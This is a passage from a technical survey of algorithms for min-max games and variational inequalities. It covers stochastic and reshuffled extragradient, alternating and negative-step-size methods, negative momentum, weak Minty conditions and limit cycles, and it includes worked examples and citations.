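The simplest way to reduce noise is to average a batch of $N$ samples, which divides the variance by $N$. On $xy$ with both step sizes at 0.5, a batch of 25 lowers the floor to $0.13\sigma^2$, and reducing the starting squared distance by a factor of a million takes 67 steps and 3,350 samples. Step sizes of 0.5 and 0.05 reach the same floor without batching, and the same reduction takes 288 steps but only 576 samples. Batching still helps when projection is slow or many machines can compute gradients at once, because it needs fewer sequential steps.

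The batches must keep growing for exact convergence. Iusem and colleagues proved that, with growing batches and step sizes bounded away from zero, extragradient reduces the mean squared natural residual at a rate of $1/K$ over $K$ iterations. Their result allows unbounded sets and noise that grows with distance. The method needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to bring the mean squared residual below $\epsilon$.

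A cheaper approach reuses old samples. The second method in Kim and Alacaoglu's paper evaluates each random sample $\xi_t$ at two points, the current one and the previous one, and keeps a running estimate of the gradient:

$$v_t = F_{\xi_t}(z_t) + (1 - \alpha_t)\big(v_{t-1} - F_{\xi_t}(z_{t-1})\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{t+1}.$$

Here $F_\xi$ is the field computed from sample $\xi$. The term in brackets corrects the old estimate for the move from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$. Our noise is additive, so the difference $F_{\xi_t}(z_t) - F_{\xi_t}(z_{t-1})$ contains no noise, and the error in $v_t$ equals the average of all the noise so far, with total variance $2\sigma^2/(t+1)$.

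The less noisy estimate permits larger steps, of order $t^{-1/2}$, and the expected tangent residual of the last iterate falls at the rate $t^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a residual of 0.01 takes $10^4$ steps instead of the $10^8$ at the rate $t^{-1/4}$. The method assumes more about the noise, requiring that the sampled fields be Lipschitz on average (in mean square) and that the players can evaluate one sample at two points. Kim and Alacaoglu note that players in a repeated game may be unable to evaluate a sample at a second point, because they see feedback only for the action they have just played.

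### Noise from a finite dataset

When the game is an average over $n$ data points, $F = \frac1n\sum_i F_i$, the noise comes from choosing a random $i$. Emmanouilidis, Vidal and Loizou (2024), in *Stochastic Extragradient with Random Reshuffling*, bound its variance by a multiple of $\|z - z^*\|^2$ plus twice the mean of $\|F_i(z^*)\|^2$. The second term is zero when every data point has the same solution. The first is usually positive, so the variance is usually not bounded on unbounded sets. For bilinear games, it is bounded there only if all the data points have the same coupling matrix.

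Nan and colleagues study a method that drives the variance to zero without growing batches. It occasionally computes the full field at a snapshot $w$ and otherwise uses the estimate $F(w) + F_i(z) - F_i(w)$, which becomes exact as $z$ and $w$ approach the same solution. With a constant step size, the method's last iterate converges geometrically under an error bound that matrix games satisfy. Its proven total computation is of the same order as that of ordinary extragradient, though it ran much faster in several of their experiments.

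Without variance reduction, the players must also decide whether to use the same data point for the trial step and the real step. Suppose there are two data points, with

$$f_1 = xy + x^2 - y^2, \qquad f_2 = xy - x^2 + y^2.$$

Suppose the data contain two points whose losses average to $xy$ and whose fields are $2z + Jz$ and $-2z + Jz$. If the players draw independent points for the trial step and the update, the trial step contributes $\eta\gamma J^2z = -\eta\gamma z$ on average, which is the usual pull toward the origin. If they use the same point for both, it contributes the average of $\eta\gamma(\pm2I + J)^2z$, which is $+3\eta\gamma z$ and pushes them away from the origin. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the mean squared distance from the origin is multiplied by 0.978 per step with independent points and by 1.178 with a shared point.

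Yoon and Loizou proved the stronger result that same-sample extragradient diverges with probability 1 on some monotone game, even with the two-step-size repair. They also showed that using the same sample for both steps requires every $F_i$ to be Lipschitz with a common constant. Without this condition, the method can converge to a point that isn't a solution, even on a compact set.

Using the same data point for both gradients of an extragradient step can also be the better choice. If $f_1 = 3xy$ and $f_2 = -xy$, each step is then an ordinary extragradient step on a bilinear game with its saddle point at the origin, so the distance to the origin shrinks at every step for $\eta = \gamma < 1/3$. With independent points and equal step sizes, the mean squared distance grows by a factor of $1 + 3\eta^2 + 25\eta^4$ at every step.

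### Random reshuffling

In practice, programs rarely draw data points independently. They shuffle the dataset, go through it once, and shuffle again, which is called random reshuffling. Over one full pass, or epoch, the deviations $F_i - F$ evaluated at the same point add up to zero, so most of the noise cancels if the players move little during the epoch.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues proved that, for strongly monotone and for affine monotone games, the mean squared distance after sufficiently many epochs $K$ is of order $1/(nK^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/(nK)$ for independent draws. With $n = 1{,}000$ data points and $K = 100$ epochs, ignoring constants, that is $10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. Their proof uses a trial step twice as large as the real step.

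They also claimed a rate for games that are only monotone. Chae, Yun and Kim (2025), in *Stochastic Extragradient with Flip-Flop Shuffling & Anchoring*, report an apparent error in that proof and construct a convex-concave game on which same-sample extragradient diverges, both with reshuffling and with flip-flop shuffling, which goes through the shuffled data once forward and once backward.

Linear fields $F_i(z) = A_iz$ show what goes wrong and how to fix it. Let $S = \sum_i A_i$, and take real steps of size $\eta$ and trial steps of size $\eta/2$. Multiplying out a forward and a backward pass gives

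$$z \mapsto z - 2\eta Sz + 2\eta^2S^2z + \text{terms of order } \eta^3.$$

Up to second-order terms in $\eta$, the order of the data no longer matters, and the epoch is an extragradient step on $S$ with trial step $\eta$ and real step $2\eta$. The trial step should not be shorter than the real step. For $S = J$, this epoch multiplies the squared distance to the solution by $1 + 4\eta^4$. Averaging the epoch's start and end points gives $z - \eta Sz + \eta^2S^2z$, an ordinary extragradient step.

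Chae and colleagues use this kind of averaging. They also call it anchoring, although it pulls toward the start of the epoch instead of the start of the run. They prove that the smallest mean squared norm of $F$ over $K$ epochs is of order $K^{-1/3}$, up to logarithms, for unconstrained games where only the average field has to be monotone. Each $F_i$ must be Lipschitz and have a Lipschitz derivative, and the standard deviation of the noise may grow in proportion to $\|F(z)\|$.

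## Updating the two players differently: convergence outside the variational inequality

Every method so far has updated the stacked vector $z = (x, y)$ as one block, using only the field $F$. In a min-max problem, we also know which coordinates belong to the minimizer, so a method can use a different update rule for each player. On unconstrained games, this is enough to make plain gradient steps converge.

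### Taking turns

The simplest way to treat the players differently is to let $x$ move first and $y$ respond to the new $x$. On $f = xy$, alternating descent-ascent is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta x_{k+1}.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the step matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\eta \\ \eta & 1 - \eta^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is 1. The step therefore preserves areas in the plane, whereas the simultaneous step has determinant $1 + \eta^2$ and enlarges them.

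The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ also never changes. Let $(x', y')$ be the new point. Since $y' - \eta x' = y$, we have $y'^2 - \eta x'y' = y'y = y^2 + \eta x'y$. Since $x' + \eta y = x$, we have $x'^2 + \eta x'y = x'x = x^2 - \eta xy$. Adding these and cancelling $\eta x'y$ gives $x'^2 + y'^2 - \eta x'y' = x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$.

For $\eta < 2$, the players therefore stay on an ellipse around the saddle point, neither converging nor diverging. From $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.5$, their distance from the saddle point stays between 0.89 and 1.15, and they go around it about once every 12 steps.

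The averages do converge, even without constraints. Summing the steps shows that the mean of $x_1, \dots, x_K$ is $(y_K - y_0)/(\eta K)$, and the numerator is now bounded. With $\eta = 0.5$, the mean of a hundred points lies within 0.05 of the saddle point, whereas with simultaneous steps it was about 1,400 away. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) credits both the conserved quantity and the $1/K$ rate for unconstrained bilinear games to a 2020 paper by Bailey and colleagues.

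Alternation helps more when the players have curvature. In the game $\tfrac\mu2x^2 + xy - \tfrac\mu2y^2$, the alternating update has determinant $(1 - \eta\mu)^2$, and if $\eta^2 < 4(1 - \eta\mu)$, each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1 - \eta\mu)^2$ in the long run. For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, reducing the squared distance by a factor of a million takes about 66 steps, compared with 1,390 for simultaneous updates with the best step size. The guarantee for all strongly monotone games is weaker. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* proves a bound of order $\kappa^{1.5}$ steps for alternating updates, compared with $\kappa^2$ for simultaneous ones.

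### Stepping backward

Suppose the players use step sizes $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ that may differ and may change over time. On $xy$, the simultaneous step has determinant $1 + \alpha_k\beta_k$. If no step size is ever negative, the determinant is at least 1, so areas never shrink and the method can't bring every starting point to the saddle point. The same argument applies if the players always use equal step sizes, even negative ones, because the determinant is then $1 + \alpha_k^2$. The method also fails if each player's step size is constant, whatever their signs, because the step matrix has eigenvalues $1 \pm \sqrt{-\alpha\beta}$, and at least one of them has absolute value 1 or more.

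So the step sizes must change over time, differ between the players and sometimes be negative. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, found schedules with all three properties that do converge. They call them slingshot step sizes. In the simplest one, both players first step down the slope of $f$, and then both step up it by the same step size:

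$$z_1 = z_0 - h\nabla f(z_0), \qquad z_2 = z_1 + h\nabla f(z_1).$$

The second player moves backward in the first step, and the first player moves backward in the second step. On $xy$ with $h = 0.5$, the players go from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.5)$ and then to $(0.75, 0)$. Their distance to the saddle point rises from 1 to 1.12, then falls to 0.75. In general, each pair of steps multiplies this distance by $|1 - h^2|$, so with $h = 1$ the players reach the saddle point in two steps.

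The calculation extends to any quadratic game. Put the saddle point at the origin, so that $\nabla f(z) = Hz$ for a symmetric matrix $H$. Then

$$z_2 = (I + hH)(I - hH)z_0 = (I - h^2H^2)z_0.$$

The forward and backward moves cancel, leaving a gradient descent step of size $h^2$ on $\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2$, which both players are in effect minimizing together. Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, where going forward and then back at a slightly different angle moves the car sideways.

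Extragradient also relies on a second-order term to pull the iterates inward on $xy$, but that term applies the matrix of $F$ twice and can push them outward when the players have curvature. The matrix $H^2$ never pushes them outward, because $H$ is symmetric.

After $N$ pairs with sizes $h_0, \dots, h_{N-1}$, the error along an eigenvector of $H^2$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\prod_t(1 - h_t^2\lambda)$. Choosing the step sizes therefore amounts to choosing a polynomial in $\lambda$ that equals 1 at zero and is as small as possible on the range of eigenvalues. The solution comes from Chebyshev polynomials, which Young used in 1953 to choose step sizes for minimizing quadratics.

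On the game $x_1y_1 + 0.1\,x_2y_2$, extragradient needed about 2,770 steps to reduce the weak pair's squared distance a millionfold. Given only that the couplings lie between 0.1 and 1, the Chebyshev schedule guarantees that reduction for both pairs in 76 steps. This is the best possible rate for any method that uses only gradients.

Equal and opposite steps fail when the gradient is constant over a region. Let a lone minimizer's cost be $x^2/2$ for $|x| \le 1$ and $|x| - \tfrac12$ beyond. Far enough outside $[-1, 1]$, the slope is the same at both points, so the second step exactly undoes the first. For general convex-concave games, Shugart and Altschuler keep some net forward movement and flip a coin for each pair of steps:

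- On heads, $x$ takes a normal step while $y$ steps backward. Then $y$ alone takes a normal step from the new point.
- On tails, the players swap roles.

To second order in $h$, the average movement over a pair is half a step of ordinary descent-ascent plus half a step of descent on $\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2$. For every convex-concave $f$ with an $L$-Lipschitz gradient, and every $h < 1/(3L)$, the expected squared gradient norm averaged over $N$ pairs is at most

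$$\frac{2D^2}{h^2(1 - 3Lh)N},$$

where $D$ is the starting distance from a saddle point. With the best $h$, this is about $122L^2D^2/N$. Under strong monotonicity, the last iterate needs order $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, like extragradient.

On $xy$, a pair multiplies the mean squared distance by $1 - h^2/2 + h^4/2$. An extragradient step of the same size also uses two gradients but multiplies the mean squared distance by $1 - h^2 + h^4$, so it makes about twice the progress.

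### What stacking the players costs

To compute $\nabla f$ from $F$, we have to flip the sign of the second player's half, but a variational inequality doesn't specify which coordinates belong to that player. Monotonicity does not depend on the order of the coordinates, and a general monotone field has no division into players. A method for variational inequalities can therefore move only along combinations of past values of $F$.

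In *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (November 2025), Shugart and Altschuler measured how much this restriction slows convergence on unconstrained quadratic games. Let $S$ be the matrix that flips the sign of $y$, so that $F(z) = SHz$.

1. After $T$ gradients, a method that moves along values of $F$ has error $p(SH)(z_0 - z^*)$, where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $T$ with $p(0) = 1$.
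2. A method that treats the players differently can produce $p(H)(z_0 - z^*)$ for any such $p$, with slingshot steps for example.
3. The eigenvalues of $H$ are real and lie between $-L$ and $L$. The eigenvalues of $SH$ can lie anywhere in the half-disc of complex numbers with absolute value at most $L$ and non-negative real part.
4. That half-disc contains the imaginary segment from $-iL$ to $iL$, which is the interval from $-L$ to $L$ turned by 90 degrees, and much else besides. Keeping a polynomial small on the half-disc is harder.

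The earlier lower bound for all gradient methods rested on Bernstein's inequality for an interval. A version for the half-disc gives the lower bound for methods that use only $F$. To leading order in $T$, the guarantees are

$$\|\nabla f(z_T)\| \le \frac{LD}{T} \quad\text{with separate rules}, \qquad \|\nabla f(z_T)\| \ge \frac{3\sqrt3}{2}\cdot\frac{LD}{T} \quad\text{in the worst case without}.$$

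The constant $3\sqrt3/2$ is about 2.6. With $L = D = 1$, slingshot steps bring the gradient norm below 0.01 in 100 evaluations on every quadratic game, which exactly matches the earlier lower bound for all gradient methods. Any method that uses only $F$, including extragradient, the optimistic method and anchoring, needs about 260 evaluations on some game, even if it adapts its steps to the gradients it computes. When both players have curvature, the numbers of steps differ by a factor of about 1.3.

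The gap is a constant factor, so both kinds of method have the same order of convergence. The faster schedule requires fixing the number of steps in advance, and for 100 steps its largest step size is about $32/L$, whereas extragradient's must stay below $1/L$. Steps as large as $32/L$ are expected to amplify rounding errors and noise.

### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a multiple $\beta$ of the previous move to each step. In minimization, a positive $\beta$ speeds up convergence. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, noticed that people training generative networks had been using smaller and smaller values, and tried going below zero. With alternating updates, the method is

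$$\begin{aligned} x_{k+1} &= x_k - \eta\nabla_xf(x_k, y_k) + \beta(x_k - x_{k-1}), \\ y_{k+1} &= y_k + \eta\nabla_yf(x_{k+1}, y_k) + \beta(y_k - y_{k-1}). \end{aligned}$$

With momentum $\beta = -\tfrac12$, each update subtracts half of the player's previous step. Gidel and colleagues proved that on bilinear games, alternating updates converge for suitable negative $\beta$, while simultaneous updates diverge for every $\beta$.

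The game $xy$ shows why both changes are needed. For small $\eta$ and $\beta$ between $-1$ and 1, each step multiplies the squared distance in the long run by about

$$1 + \frac{(1 + \beta)\eta^2}{(1 - \beta)^3} \ \text{ (simultaneous)}, \qquad 1 + \frac{2\beta\eta^2}{(1 - \beta)^3} \ \text{ (alternating)}.$$

The simultaneous factor is always above 1, so negative momentum only slows the divergence. The alternating factor drops below 1 as soon as $\beta$ is negative, and it is smallest at $\beta = -\tfrac12$.

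For strongly monotone games, simultaneous updates can converge, and negative momentum speeds them up. *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang and Wang, 2020) shows that negative momentum with the best $\eta$ and $\beta$ needs order $\kappa^{1.5}$ steps near the solution, compared with $\kappa^2$ for plain descent-ascent and $\kappa$ for the optimistic method. Ignoring constants, $\kappa = 100$ gives roughly 1,000 steps for negative momentum, 10,000 for descent-ascent and 100 for the optimistic method.

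Their argument uses the stacked field. Tuning a momentum method amounts to fitting an ellipse that contains the possible eigenvalues of the derivative matrix of $F$ but not zero, and even the best ellipse gives an iteration count that scales as $\kappa^{1.5}$. The title describes negative momentum as suboptimal, but the lower bound does not cover alternating updates.

Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, settled the alternating case in April 2026. With $\beta = -\tfrac12$ and $\eta = 1/(5L)$, on every unconstrained convex-concave game with an $L$-Lipschitz gradient,

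$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(z_k)\|^2 \le \frac{300L^2D^2}{T}.$$

If the game also has curvature $\mu$ for both players, then $\|z_T - z^*\|^2 \le 6(1 - \eta\mu)^TD^2$, so on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps are enough. For the curved game with $\mu = 0.01$, the bound guarantees the millionfold reduction within about 7,800 steps, compared with 138,000 for plain simultaneous updates.

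The constant 300 is large and was not optimized. With $L = D = 1$, the bound guarantees a root-mean-square gradient norm of at most 0.01 after three million steps, while the extragradient guarantee needs 40,000 and applies to the last iterate. On $xy$ itself, with $L = 1$, the paper's parameters reduce the squared distance to the equilibrium by a factor of a million in about 1,160 steps.

### Searching for the proof by computer

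A convergence proof of this kind needs a quantity $V_k$ that falls at every step. The squared distance to the saddle point, the obvious candidate, can rise between steps when the players alternate. On $xy$ without momentum, we could find the right quantity, $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$, by hand. With momentum and a general $f$, Shugart and colleagues searched for it by computer.

They take $L = 1$ and let $V_k$ be a quadratic expression in each player's distance from the saddle point, current gradient and last move. They ask for

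$$V_k - V_{k+1} \ge \|\nabla f(z_k)\|^2.$$

Summing over $k$ then bounds the total of the squared gradients by $V_0$, which is at most $300D^2$.

To prove the inequality, list facts that hold for every admissible $f$, each in the form $M_i \ge 0$, and look for multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$V_k - V_{k+1} - \|\nabla f(z_k)\|^2 = \sum_i\lambda_iM_i + (\text{a sum of squares}).$$

If $\eta$ and $\beta$ are fixed, the coefficients of $V$, the multipliers and the coefficients of the squares all enter linearly, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with standard solvers. Searching over $\eta$ and $\beta$ as well would make the problem nonconvex, so these two had to be chosen separately.

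The list had 72 candidate inequalities, and the final proof uses nine. The second player's part of $V$ came out as

$$120\|y - y^*\|^2 + \|\nabla_yf\|^2 + 40\|w\|^2 - 80\langle y - y^*, w\rangle - 8\langle\nabla_yf, w\rangle,$$

where $w$ is that player's last move. The first player's part has an additional term, $-16.2\,\langle x - x^*, \nabla_xf\rangle$, because the players do not play the same role. A solver's output is only approximate, so the authors replaced it with exact fractions and checked algebraically that the remainder is a sum of squares for every $\mu$ from 0 up to 1.

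The variational inequality relies on monotonicity of $F$, which is too weak to prove this theorem. As the first section showed, monotonicity comes from adding four tangent inequalities for $f$, which cancels the values of $f$. The program needs those inequalities separately, and it also needs them at mixed points such as $(x_k, y_{k+1})$, which the method never visits. At any finite set of points, monotonicity of $F$ is strictly weaker than convexity-concavity of $f$.

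### Constraints

The theorems on slingshot steps and negative momentum assume that both players are unconstrained. Extragradient's guarantees hold on every closed convex set, which is a strong reason to keep the variational inequality formulation.

Projection can break the cancellation that slingshot steps rely on. Suppose a single player minimizes $(x + 1)^2/2$ over $[0, 1]$, where the solution is $x = 0$, using the equal-and-opposite schedule with a small $h$. If the player starts at the solution, the forward step would leave the interval, so projection returns the player to 0. The backward step then moves the player to $h$, and every later pair of steps also ends at $h$. Reversing the order of the steps fixes this example but creates the same problem for a maximizer. Shugart and Altschuler leave constrained games and noisy gradients as open questions.

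More is known about plain alternating steps under constraints. Superhuman poker programs have long updated the players in turn because this works much better in practice. Nan and colleagues proved in 2025 that when projected alternating descent-ascent is run on a matrix game, the duality gap of the averaged iterates shrinks at the rate $1/T$, provided that the step size is small enough and some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, as in rock-paper-scissors. Without such an equilibrium, they proved the $1/T$ rate only locally.

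They also used semidefinite programs to compute the worst possible gap over all bilinear games on bounded convex sets, for each number of steps from 5 to 50. The results suggest that alternating steps achieve $1/T$ in general when the step size is tuned to the number of steps, and that simultaneous steps achieve only $1/\sqrt T$. Nobody has yet proved this pattern.

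## Nonconvex games that satisfy a weaker condition

Suppose the payoff is $f(x, y) = e^{xy}$ on the square $[-1, 1]^2$. This function is convex in $y$ as well as in $x$, so the game is not convex-concave. But the exponential is increasing, so both players rank their choices as they do in the game $xy$, and the origin is still the saddle point. The field is $F(z) = e^{xy}(y, -x)$, which is the field of $xy$ multiplied by the positive factor $e^{xy}$.

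Extragradient solves this game, and the proof is almost the same as in the convex-concave case. Games further from that class require larger changes to the proof, and eventually it fails.

### One line of Korpelevich's proof

Korpelevich's proof uses monotonicity only once, to show that $z^*$ satisfies Minty's inequality at the trial points. Her key inequality therefore holds for every Lipschitz field that has at least one solution of Minty's inequality. This assumption is called the Minty condition. Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities*, assume it instead of monotonicity to analyze a family of extragradient-type methods, some of which also use higher derivatives of $F$.

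A field $F$ is pseudo-monotone if $\langle F(u), v - u\rangle \ge 0$ implies $\langle F(v), v - u\rangle \ge 0$. This is stronger than the Minty condition, because every solution of the variational inequality then also solves Minty's form. The field of $e^{xy}$ is pseudo-monotone because it is a monotone field multiplied by a positive function, which does not change the sign of either inner product. It is not monotone, since its second component decreases in $y$ whenever $x \ne 0$.

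Facchinei and Pang's extragradient theorem applies to such fields with any constant step below $1/L$. For $e^{xy}$ on the square, $L = 3e \approx 8.15$, so a step of 0.1 is small enough. From $(1, 0)$, the first extragradient step lowers the squared distance to the origin from 1 to 0.990. A descent-ascent step from the same point moves perpendicular to the direction of the origin, as it does for $xy$, and raises the squared distance to 1.01.

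The Minty condition alone gives a weaker guarantee. The trial steps still shrink to zero, so every limit point of the iterates solves the variational inequality, and the smallest of the first $K$ trial steps falls like $1/\sqrt K$. But a solution need not be a saddle point. For example, a single player minimizing $x^3$ on $[-1, 1]$ has the field $3x^2$ and a minimum at $-1$, which solves Minty's form because $3x^2(x + 1) \ge 0$. The variational inequality also has a solution at $x = 0$, where the slope vanishes. Extragradient started from $x = 1$ with a step of 0.1 approaches 0 without passing it, and is at about 0.003 after a thousand steps.

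### The weak Minty condition

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, allowed the inner product to be negative, within limits. Their weak Minty condition, for games without constraints, is that some solution $z^*$ satisfies

$$\langle F(z), z - z^*\rangle \ge -\delta\|F(z)\|^2 \quad \text{for all } z.$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is the Minty condition. A larger $\delta$ lets the players' preferred move $-F(z)$ point away from $z^*$, by an amount that must go to zero as $F(z)$ does.

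A stronger assumption is older. A field is cohypomonotone if

$$\langle F(z) - F(w), z - w\rangle \ge -\delta\|F(z) - F(w)\|^2$$

for every pair of points, which is co-coercivity with a negative constant. Setting $w = z^*$, where $F$ is zero, gives the weak Minty condition. If $F$ has an inverse, cohypomonotonicity means that adding $\delta$ times the identity to the inverse makes it monotone. The weak Minty condition is strictly broader. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example from two-player reinforcement learning, a version of von Neumann's ratio game, that satisfies it but is not cohypomonotone and has no Minty solution.

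The quadratic family from the first section shows what kind of game this admits. Put $a = -0.1$ and $b = 1$, so that

$$f(x, y) = -0.05x^2 + xy + 0.05y^2.$$

Now $\langle F(z), z\rangle = -0.1\|z\|^2$ and $\|F(z)\|^2 = 1.01\|z\|^2$, so the condition holds at the origin with $\delta \approx 0.099$. Each player's own curvature has the wrong sign, so the origin is the minimizer's worst point on the line $y = 0$ and the maximizer's worst point on the line $x = 0$. It is a critical point, meaning $F$ is zero there, but not a saddle point. Theorems that assume the weak Minty condition show convergence to critical points, which need not be equilibria.

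### A long trial step and a short real one

The modified method, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call EG+, uses a longer step for the trial than for the real move:

$$\bar z_k = z_k - \gamma F(z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(\bar z_k), \qquad \eta < \gamma.$$

The same split fixed extragradient under noise by preserving the curvature that the trial step supplies. Here that curvature must outweigh the violation $\delta$.

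Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, found the exact tolerance. Without constraints, their argument is short. Take $\gamma = 1/L$.

1. The Lipschitz condition gives $\|F(\bar z_k) - F(z_k)\| \le \|F(z_k)\|$. Squaring this and cancelling $\|F(z_k)\|^2$ leaves $\langle F(\bar z_k), F(z_k)\rangle \ge \tfrac12\|F(\bar z_k)\|^2$.
2. Split $z_k - z^*$ into $\bar z_k - z^*$ and $\gamma F(z_k)$. The weak Minty condition bounds the first part and step 1 bounds the second, so
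$$\langle F(\bar z_k), z_k - z^*\rangle \ge \big(\tfrac{\gamma}{2} - \delta\big)\|F(\bar z_k)\|^2.$$
3. Expanding the square of the real step then gives
$$\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - \eta(\gamma - 2\delta - \eta)\|F(\bar z_k)\|^2.$$

The distance falls whenever $\eta < 1/L - 2\delta$, and such an $\eta$ exists exactly when $\delta < 1/(2L)$. Diakonikolas and colleagues had proved convergence for $\delta < 1/(8L)$ with $\eta = 1/(2L)$. With the best $\eta$, summing over $K$ steps from distance $D$ shows that the smallest $\|F(\bar z_k)\|$ is at most

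$$\frac{2LD}{(1 - 2\delta L)\sqrt K}.$$

For $L = D = 1$ and a target of 0.01, this takes 40,000 steps when $\delta = 0$, 160,000 when $\delta = 0.25$, and 4 million when $\delta = 0.45$. The figure for $\delta = 0$ matches the earlier bound for extragradient.

The quadratic game also shows that the limit is sharp. Write $c = \delta L$ and $\eta = \alpha/L$. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by exactly

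$$1 - 2\alpha(1 + c)(1 - 2c - \alpha),$$

so with this trial step the method converges only if $\alpha < 1 - 2c$. For $a = -0.1$ and $b = 1$, half-length real steps give a factor of 0.669. Ordinary extragradient, with $\alpha = 1$, gives 1.44 and diverges. Shorter steps rescue it only within a range: with both steps at 0.5 the factor is 0.947, but with both at 0.1 it is 1.011, because the trial step is then too short to make up for the wrong curvature. Once $|a|$ exceeds about 0.58 times $b$, no real step works with a trial step of $1/L$.

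Pethick and colleagues extended the method to constrained games, such as the ratio game, which the earlier theorem did not cover. The usual way to handle noisy gradients is to shrink the steps over time, but convergence is not guaranteed once the trial step is shorter than $2\delta$. Earlier work kept the steps fixed and increased the number of samples per gradient. Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023), in *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, keep the trial step fixed and shrink only the real step. Their method needs one more gradient evaluation per iteration, and they prove that it converges with probability 1.

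### The Forsaken game

When the violation is too large, the players can end up circling forever. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, give an example with one variable per player:

$$f(x, y) = x(y - 0.45) + \varphi(x) - \varphi(y), \qquad \varphi(u) = \tfrac14u^2 - \tfrac12u^4 + \tfrac16u^6.$$

Later papers call it Forsaken. Its only critical point is near $(0.078, 0.412)$. The gradient flow $dz/dt = -F(z)$ converges to that point from nearby. From farther out it does not, and we can see this from the distance $r$ to the origin. Along the flow,

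$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}r^2 = 0.45x - \tfrac12r^2 + 2r^4 - r^6 + x^2y^2(3r^2 - 4).$$

On the circle $r^2 = 1.25$ the right side is at least 0.03 in every direction, so the players move outward. On the circle $r = 2$ it is at most $-1.1$, so they move inward. (Hsieh and colleagues' printed proof uses $r^2 = 2$ as the outer circle, but the distance grows at $(1, 1)$ on that circle. The larger circle repairs the argument.) Players that start between the two circles therefore stay there, and the only critical point lies inside the inner circle, at $r = 0.42$. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a flow in the plane that stays in a ring with no critical points must approach a closed orbit.

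Descent-ascent with a small step $\eta$ follows the flow up to an error of order $\eta^2$ per step. Since the radial motion on both circles is bounded away from zero, the players cannot leave the ring if the step is small enough. The same holds for extragradient, which evaluates $F$ at a point of order $\eta$ away. This changes the direction of motion by order $\eta$, too little to reverse the radial motion.

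Extragradient escaped the cycles of $xy$, so why not this one? In $xy$ the flow keeps a constant distance from the saddle point, and the small inward pull of order $\eta^2$ decides the outcome. In Forsaken the flow itself draws the players onto the cycle, at order $\eta$. Another example from Hsieh and colleagues lets us compare the two effects:

$$f(x, y) = xy + \varepsilon\big(\tfrac12y^2 - \tfrac14y^4\big).$$

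Averaged over a turn, the flow changes $r^2$ at the rate $\varepsilon r^2(1 - \tfrac34r^2)$, so for small $\varepsilon$ there is an attracting cycle near $r^2 = 4/3$. Extragradient with step size $\eta$ also subtracts $\eta^2r^2$ from $r^2$ at each step. The two effects cancel near $r^2 = \tfrac43(1 - \eta/\varepsilon)$, so the cycle exists only if $\eta < \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, steps of 0.1 bring the players to the origin, while steps of 0.001 leave them circling it at a distance of about 1.1.

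This explains why so many methods whose steps shrink to zero can get trapped in a cycle. Hsieh and colleagues proved that if such a method starts near an attracting cycle with small enough steps, it converges to the cycle with probability as close to 1 as we like, even with noisy gradients. The result covers descent-ascent, extragradient, the optimistic method, the proximal point method, and their alternating versions. Averaging the iterates does not help either. In their plots, the average settles at a point that is not critical.

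### Escaping the cycle

The proof above used $L$ only to compare $F$ at two points, $z_k$ and $\bar z_k$. If $F$ changes slowly between them, a trial step much longer than $1/L$ is safe, and the tolerated violation becomes half the trial step used. Pethick and colleagues' CurvatureEG+ therefore starts from a trial step slightly below $1/\|JF(z_k)\|$, where $JF$ is the derivative matrix of $F$, and shortens it until the change in $F$ is small enough for that step. It then sets the real step by projecting onto a hyperplane, much as Sun's method does.

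On Forsaken, restricted to the square where both variables lie between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, the worst violation is at least 0.478, while $1/(2L)$ is about 0.04. In simulations, extragradient, EG+ with half-length real steps and a version that adapts only the real step all went to the cycle, but CurvatureEG+ reached the critical point. No theorem predicts that CurvatureEG+ would succeed here, because the guarantee would need trial steps above 0.95 throughout, and the rule permits at most about 0.70 near the critical point.

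The critical point is also not a very good solution, although Hsieh and colleagues describe it as desirable. Because $f$ is convex in $y$ there, the maximizer is at a local minimum of its own payoff. Moving from $y = 0.41$ to about 1.31 would raise that payoff by 0.30.

Pethick and colleagues built a relative of Forsaken in which the critical point, the origin, is a true equilibrium. The game is $xy + \psi(x) - \psi(y)$ with $\psi(u) = \tfrac13u^2 - \tfrac13u^4 + \tfrac{2}{21}u^6$, on the square where both variables lie between $-4/3$ and $4/3$. The violation at the origin is about 0.120, below the tolerance of 0.165, so their theorem applies even though the flow has an attracting cycle. With exact gradients, every method they tried converged. With noisy gradients, extragradient with both step sizes shrinking went to the cycle, while the variant with a fixed trial step size escaped it.

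### Polyak–Łojasiewicz games

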